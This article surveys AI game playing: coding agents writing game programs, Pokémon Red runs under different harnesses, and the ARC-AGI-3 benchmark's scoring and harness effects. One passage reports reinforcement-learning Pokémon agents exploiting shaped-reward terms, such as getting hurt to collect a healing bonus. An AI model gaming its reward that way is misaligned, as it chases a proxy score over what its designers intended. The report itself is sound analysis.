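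The researchers also tried to improve the small model's play in one game, Stack, in which the player drops moving blocks onto a tower. Further training, largely directed by GPT-6 Astra, raised the average height of its towers from 1.75 layers to 3.25; the target was 30. Code policies averaged about five layers. In a simulator written by Astra, a hand-written program completed the tower in 14 of 16 games, but its author knew the simulator's exact colours and geometry.

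Models can also keep repairing a bad approach. In one Snake experiment, several copies of a model worked on the same task and could inspect one another's code. One copy estimated the snake's movement from pixels, and its first four programs collected 0, 0, 2 and 1 of the six apples. After seeing another copy treat the screen as a grid, it did the same and searched for a path to each apple, and its next program collected all six.

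### Tokens, dollars and pretraining

Eight minutes of play is very little practice, but the model also has to produce text. Qiu and colleagues allowed 262,144 output tokens, or pieces of words, in each run. A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter for every token. For a 27-billion-parameter model, that gives

2 × 27 billion × 262,144 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations

This is about 0.00016 petaflop/s-days, or six times OpenAI's estimate for training an early Atari network. The first figure leaves out all of the model's text and image input.

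Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, used coding agents to write controllers for 13 simulated fluid-flow problems. The best code controllers matched or beat the best reinforcement learning result on ten of them, using the same number of simulator steps. On one problem, Codex wrote 74,000 tokens but read over 21 million, nearly all of them stored from earlier requests and so cheaper to process. Codex and Claude cost about $12 to $13 per problem on average.

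None of these figures include the computation that trained the language model. Attributing all of it to one game would be unfair, since the same model does many other jobs. But the model could not write the program without pretraining, so the small number of game steps understates the computation the method requires. The finished program needs little computation, and the 2048 player could run on almost any computer.

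### Whether maintenance held scripts back

Weng argues that many hand-written rules were strong enough but too hard to maintain. A programmer adds a rule that fixes one case but breaks another, and after enough patches nobody dares to delete anything. A coding agent can rerun old tests after every change, keep notes on failed ideas and simplify the code. Weng therefore expects rules that were once temporary patches to become worth keeping.

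The Breakout run fits this argument because each rule is simple and the work was in finding the fault and checking that the fix broke nothing else. But Breakout has few rules and the experiment was short, so the run is weak evidence about maintaining a large program for years.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* They collected 12 games from a yearly programming contest at Tsinghua University and 1,920 programs from past contests. Seven language models wrote new programs to compete against those programs. Each model could choose opponents for 128 test matches and play the full set 16 times.

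Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in six games. No model came first in the other six, five of which were among the half of the games with the longest rules. The models revised their code using results against the same fixed contest programs they were finally ranked against, so a first place doesn't show how well a program would do against new opponents.

GLM-5.3 did the kind of patching and checking that Weng has in mind. In Dorado, a game about mining gold and training heroes, it rose from 41st to second after it stopped sending several miners to the same mine, where the extra ones earned nothing, and concentrated upgrades on two heroes. Two other revisions dropped it to 46th and 43rd, but it restored its best version each time.

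Yang and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 three times as many matches in four harder games. Its best program improved moderately in two of the games, did not improve in the other two, and came first in none. In Miracle, a battle game on a hexagonal grid, the model had reached 26th place by studying its own matches. It reached 15th in a separate run in which it studied matches between other players' programs. This single comparison suggests that the model had lacked good ideas as well as time to maintain its code.

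Maintenance was one obstacle, but Weng also accepts that code has other limits. Weng doubts that an agent could write plain Python, without a neural network, to recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

### Whether Sutton's argument covers these programs

Weng's Breakout result is better seen as an instance of Sutton's claim than as a refutation of it. Sutton advised designers to build in methods for discovering knowledge instead of the knowledge itself, and a coding agent is such a method. The Breakout program resembles the work he warned researchers against, because it contains rules about walls, bricks and fast balls that are useless in most other games. But a general system, not a person, wrote those rules. That system was trained with an enormous amount of data and computation, and it used the same procedure to write different rules for other games. The 2025 Atari study is a more mixed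 case, because people divided up the problem and suggested strategies.

Brooks's objection still applies, because language models learn from text and code that people wrote. That material probably includes advice on Atari games and many programs that track a ball. The human work is now in the training data, where it is hard to measure.

Sutton's claim also depends on whether results keep improving as computation grows, and the evidence is mixed. In the browser games, taking the best of one, two, three and four code runs gave 47.80%, 57.84%, 62.44% and 65.21%, so each extra run added less. Changing the model made a larger difference in the fluid-flow experiments. On seven problems with the same instructions and number of simulator steps, Gemini 3 Pro averaged a normalised score of 0.50 and GPT-5.5 averaged 1.13, where 1 is the best reinforcement learning result. If that pattern holds for games,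 better models will improve code policies more than longer rounds of revision will.

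## Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3: general models on long or unfamiliar games

The code policies for Breakout and the browser games each played a single game, as did the networks that learned Dota 2 and Stratego. A general language model can attempt a game that nobody trained it to play. It needs software called a *harness*, which turns the game into text or images, carries out the model's actions, and stores what the model should remember. Some harnesses do very little, while others contain so much knowledge of the game that they leave the model few decisions.

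Pokémon Red and ARC-AGI-3 make different demands on a general model. Pokémon Red, a role-playing game from 1996, takes a person tens of hours to finish, but a language model has already learned a lot about it from the many guides online. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of short puzzle games that come without instructions and are designed to resemble existing games as little as possible.

### Pokémon Red with a hand-shaped reward

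In Pokémon Red, the player explores a region, catches creatures and trains them in turn-based battles. To finish, the player has to beat eight gym leaders, then four experts called the Elite Four, and finally the Champion. This takes tens of thousands of decisions, so an untrained program rewarded only for the final victory would have nothing to learn from.

In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Pleines and colleagues trained a network with PPO, using a reward with terms for story events, exploration, higher levels and healing. Their agent got through Cerulean City, where the second gym leader lives. Some agents exploited individual reward terms, a common risk with shaped rewards. For instance, a bonus for healing can make it worthwhile to get hurt first. A separate project involving some of the same people reported in 2025 that a network with fewer than ten million weights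 had finished a slightly simplified version of the game. Both projects trained their networks only on Pokémon Red.

### Language models with maps and notes

Anthropic started a livestream called Claude Plays Pokémon in February 2025. Its harness gave the model screenshots, some information from the game's memory, a tool for walking to a chosen spot, and a place to keep notes. The notes matter because a whole playthrough is far more than a model can take in at once. By January 2026 the stream was using Claude Opus 4.5 and the game was still unfinished, according to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*.

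Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Pokémon Red, in May 2025. That run took 813 hours and a second took about 406, according to Google's report on the model. An independent developer wrote the harness, which built a map of the explored areas from the game's memory. It also let Gemini use separate copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. We cannot rank Claude and Gemini from these runs because each had different help.

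OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with less help, using a harness that supplied only images.

### Jev: choosing from a list

In September 2026, a much more limited kind of model finished Pokémon Red. Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, picks one option from a list and gives a confidence figure. It does not read the screen or write text. Andrew Boyd, who founded a company that sells tools for building AI agents, livestreamed the attempt. By his account, Jev beat the Champion on September 23, eight days after TypeSafe released it.

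Boyd's harness gave Jev a list of possible actions and some facts about each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read the game log and changed the actions, their wording and the facts whenever Jev got stuck. Boyd also used viewers' tips to improve the list. The project's changelog has 474 entries, most of which describe a failure and the change that followed.

Tom's Hardware reports that Jev walked into one closed entrance 53 times and crossed the same ladder 124 times in ten minutes. It beat the Elite Four but lost to the Champion's Alakazam, and had to beat all four again before it won later that day. Opus cut the text sent to Jev by about two-thirds and replaced numbers with words. When Jev was stuck in a loop, the harness queried it for a decision every six seconds instead of about once a second.

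Christian Mathiesen built a separate harness for Jev. In his first version, Jev chose the buttons directly and never left Pallet Town, the starting town. He then had the harness read the game's memory and list the legal options. He estimates that this version costs $1 to $1.70 a day to run.

| Run | What the agent received | What it chose | Main sources of knowledge about Pokémon |
|---|---|---|---|
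| Pleines and colleagues | The screen and some game variables | Buttons | The designers' reward, and practice |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Screenshots, a map and game variables | Buttons and tools | Pretraining and the harness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Images of the game | Game controls | Pretraining |
| Jev, in Boyd's run | A list of options with facts | One option | The harness, revised by Opus 5 with tips from viewers |

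Boyd's run is therefore weak evidence that Jev can play games in general. The harness and its 474 changes handled much of what a script handles in other programs, and most of that was specific to Pokémon. The run is better evidence for the method in the previous section, in which a language model repairs a game-playing program after each failure, although Boyd's program still called a model for every decision.

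### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs tests of general intelligence, describes its set of 135 games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are five keys, an undo action and a click on a cell, though many games use only some of these. The game waits for each action, so quick reactions don't help.

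Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. A model receives only a short message that it is playing a game and should try to win, and instructions for formatting its reply. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players could not infer the rules from cues such as a picture of a key or the colour green. Players can use basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals.

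Each ARC-AGI-3 game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. To check that luck was not enough to pass these later levels, the designers ran a random player for a million steps and required that it never beat a level after the first.

They also tested each game on ten members of the public with no special training. A game qualified if at least two people finished all its levels on their first attempt. In total, 486 people tried 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game passed this test, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

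### How the score works

The score measures how many actions the player uses, including those spent finding out the rules. Thinking is free. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle, or just below the middle if there is an even number. If this person needed h actions and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is

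(h / a)²

An agent that uses twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that uses ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, the foundation stops the agent after five times the human number, where a completed level would be worth 4%. Later levels also count for more. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
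|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 3.39 / 15, or about 23%, although it completed four of the five levels. An agent that completes only the first level can score at most 1/15, or 6.7%. Agents can score slightly extra for beating the human baseline on a level, but their score for the whole game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

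This design penalises random exploration. StochasticGoose, which won a preview contest in 2025, trained a small network to predict which actions would change the picture. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The foundation classes this method as informed search, which tries as much as possible in the hope of finding a solution.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best language model could do almost nothing in these games. The scores below come from the *semi-private* set, 55 games that the foundation keeps unpublished and uses to test companies' models.

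| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The figure for Opus 5 is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and those for Astra are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which news reports often compared, came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

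The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between actions. With the Standard harness, the model keeps the notes it writes but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning and uses *compaction*, which shortens a long history so that the model can continue from it.

In July, OpenAI had found that the foundation's harness made GPT-5.6 Sol work out the game afresh after every action, because the model could see its earlier moves and short notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit leaves room for only about 42 grids, fewer than some levels take to complete. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the model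 scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI tested its own model on the easier, public games, but the foundation found a similar effect when it tested Astra on the semi-private games. The settings in the table control how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
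|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra did better on the "none" setting with its memory intact than on the maximum setting without it. The adapter also cost less, perhaps because the model didn't have to rediscover the rules. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per attempted game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

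### Memory and game-specific help

The Provider Adapter does not contain the rules of any game, so its effect differs from that of Jev's harness. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, made a similar distinction after OpenAI's July experiment. According to The Decoder, he said that harnesses built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair. He accepted that companies would use different settings, provided they reported the settings and costs.

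*ARC-AGI-3* gives an example of more specific help. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested the harnesses on the others, which was a direct test of whether the help carried over. A team from Duke University built a harness that let a model run Python code to search its record of past moves. The help carried over very unevenly. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it.

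The Standard score is best for comparing companies' models, because every model gets the same interface. The adapter score is more relevant for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers also kept their reasoning between moves. With the adapter, Astra's maximum setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI agents could complete the games.

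Astra's notes help explain how it managed this. It invented a compact notation for each game. A line might record the turn and the player's coordinates and facing direction, or list the exact changes to make to a mechanism. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote a small library for a maze game with guards. It started with a program for finding routes, then added others for fighting and for predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against the screen.

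The games may not have been entirely unfamiliar, for two reasons. First, developers had been able to see the format in the public games for months, and the preview was over a year old. Second, *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a company could train a model on huge numbers of similar puzzles, and the foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two previous ARC benchmarks. The foundation made the private games harder and based them on different mechanics to reduce this risk, but models could still have practised on games of the same general kind.

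The low scores in March may also partly reflect difficulty reading the grids. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games as closely as possible in short strings of text. People were more efficient than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the original set, but not in the text versions. Some spatial puzzles cannot be turned into text exactly, and five games is a small sample. The foundation argues that reading the grids was not the obstacle, because the Duke harness let the same kind of model solve one game almost perfectly. But that harness also let the model use code to analyse the grids, so its result is compatible with that of *DiG-bench*.

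### Togelius's challenge

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in 2026 that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they reason that game-playing systems become very good at one task but can fail when a game changes slightly. Designers also tailor games to human intuition. A person who picks up a new game already knows a great deal about objects, space and what people might want to do, while a model may learn which button makes a character jump without learning what jumping is.

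They also note that an agent trained with rewards for curiosity may need four million keyboard interactions, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually work out even entirely new mechanics in under ten hours. They therefore propose a test in which one model has to win each of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on any of them and in about the time a person would need. They think researchers are "nowhere near solving" this.

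Astra's results refute the broad claim that models almost always fail at unseen games. The semi-private games were unpublished, and Astra learned them with fewer actions than people did. Even on the Standard harness, it scored 62.7%. But the results provide little evidence about how models would do on the proposed test, because ARC-AGI-3 games are short, wait for the player, and have fixed rules and a definite way to win, while many popular games have none of these features.

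Evidence from commercial games is more limited. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. That is a real success, but it is a single demonstration, and the model could have read about the first Slay the Spire. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* mentions that GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours. People usually finish Portal in a few hours, and solutions have been online since 2007.

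The same report describes a bot that repeatedly beat one of the hardest settings in the card game Balatro. Astra chose the strategy, Python programs did the arithmetic, and a separate tool supplied the game state and checked that each move was legal. The bot's developer, Jacopo Attolini, first said that it won reliably, but later withdrew the word "reliably". These tools are useful, but a model taking Togelius's test would have to find or build its own for each of the 100 games.

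Real-time games are a harder problem. In the browser games described earlier, neither small models playing directly nor programs written by a larger model could complete most tasks reliably. Qiu and colleagues also cite *Scaling in Games*, a study in which leading models' scores on fast 3D tasks dropped sharply when the game kept running while the models reasoned. ARC-AGI-3 has unfamiliar rules, but its games do not advance while a model reasons.

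### Agents trained across many games

Another approach is to train a single network on many games, instead of a new network for each game as with DQN. The aim is for what the network learns about moving images and ordinary controls to help it play games it wasn't trained on.

DeepMind's SIMA 2, released in 2025, combines an agent for 3D games with the reasoning of a Gemini model. It follows instructions by watching the screen and using the game's usual controls. It completed more tasks than the original SIMA in two games left out of its training, the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. Each task was to carry out an instruction, such as gathering a material, so the results do not show that SIMA 2 could finish either game by itself.

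NitroGen, from Nvidia and its collaborators, learned by behaviour cloning from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. The videos show the player's controller on the screen, so the researchers could extract the button presses automatically. After further training on games it had not seen, NitroGen succeeded at up to 52% more tasks than a network trained on those games from scratch. The gain is relative, so a 52% improvement would raise a success rate of 25% to 38%.

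After cloning, Qiu and colleagues first tried rewarding their small browser-game model for its score over whole games, which produced no clear improvement. They then credited each reply with the points scored during and after its actions, and compared that total with the totals from other attempts at the same stage of the game. The model received only a generic instruction to discover the controls and make progress, with no description of the individual game.

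Even so, the model's average progress in games left out of its training was only about 31%, while Astra's score in ARC-AGI-3 was near-perfect. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but Astra probably did better partly because it had no time limit on each move.
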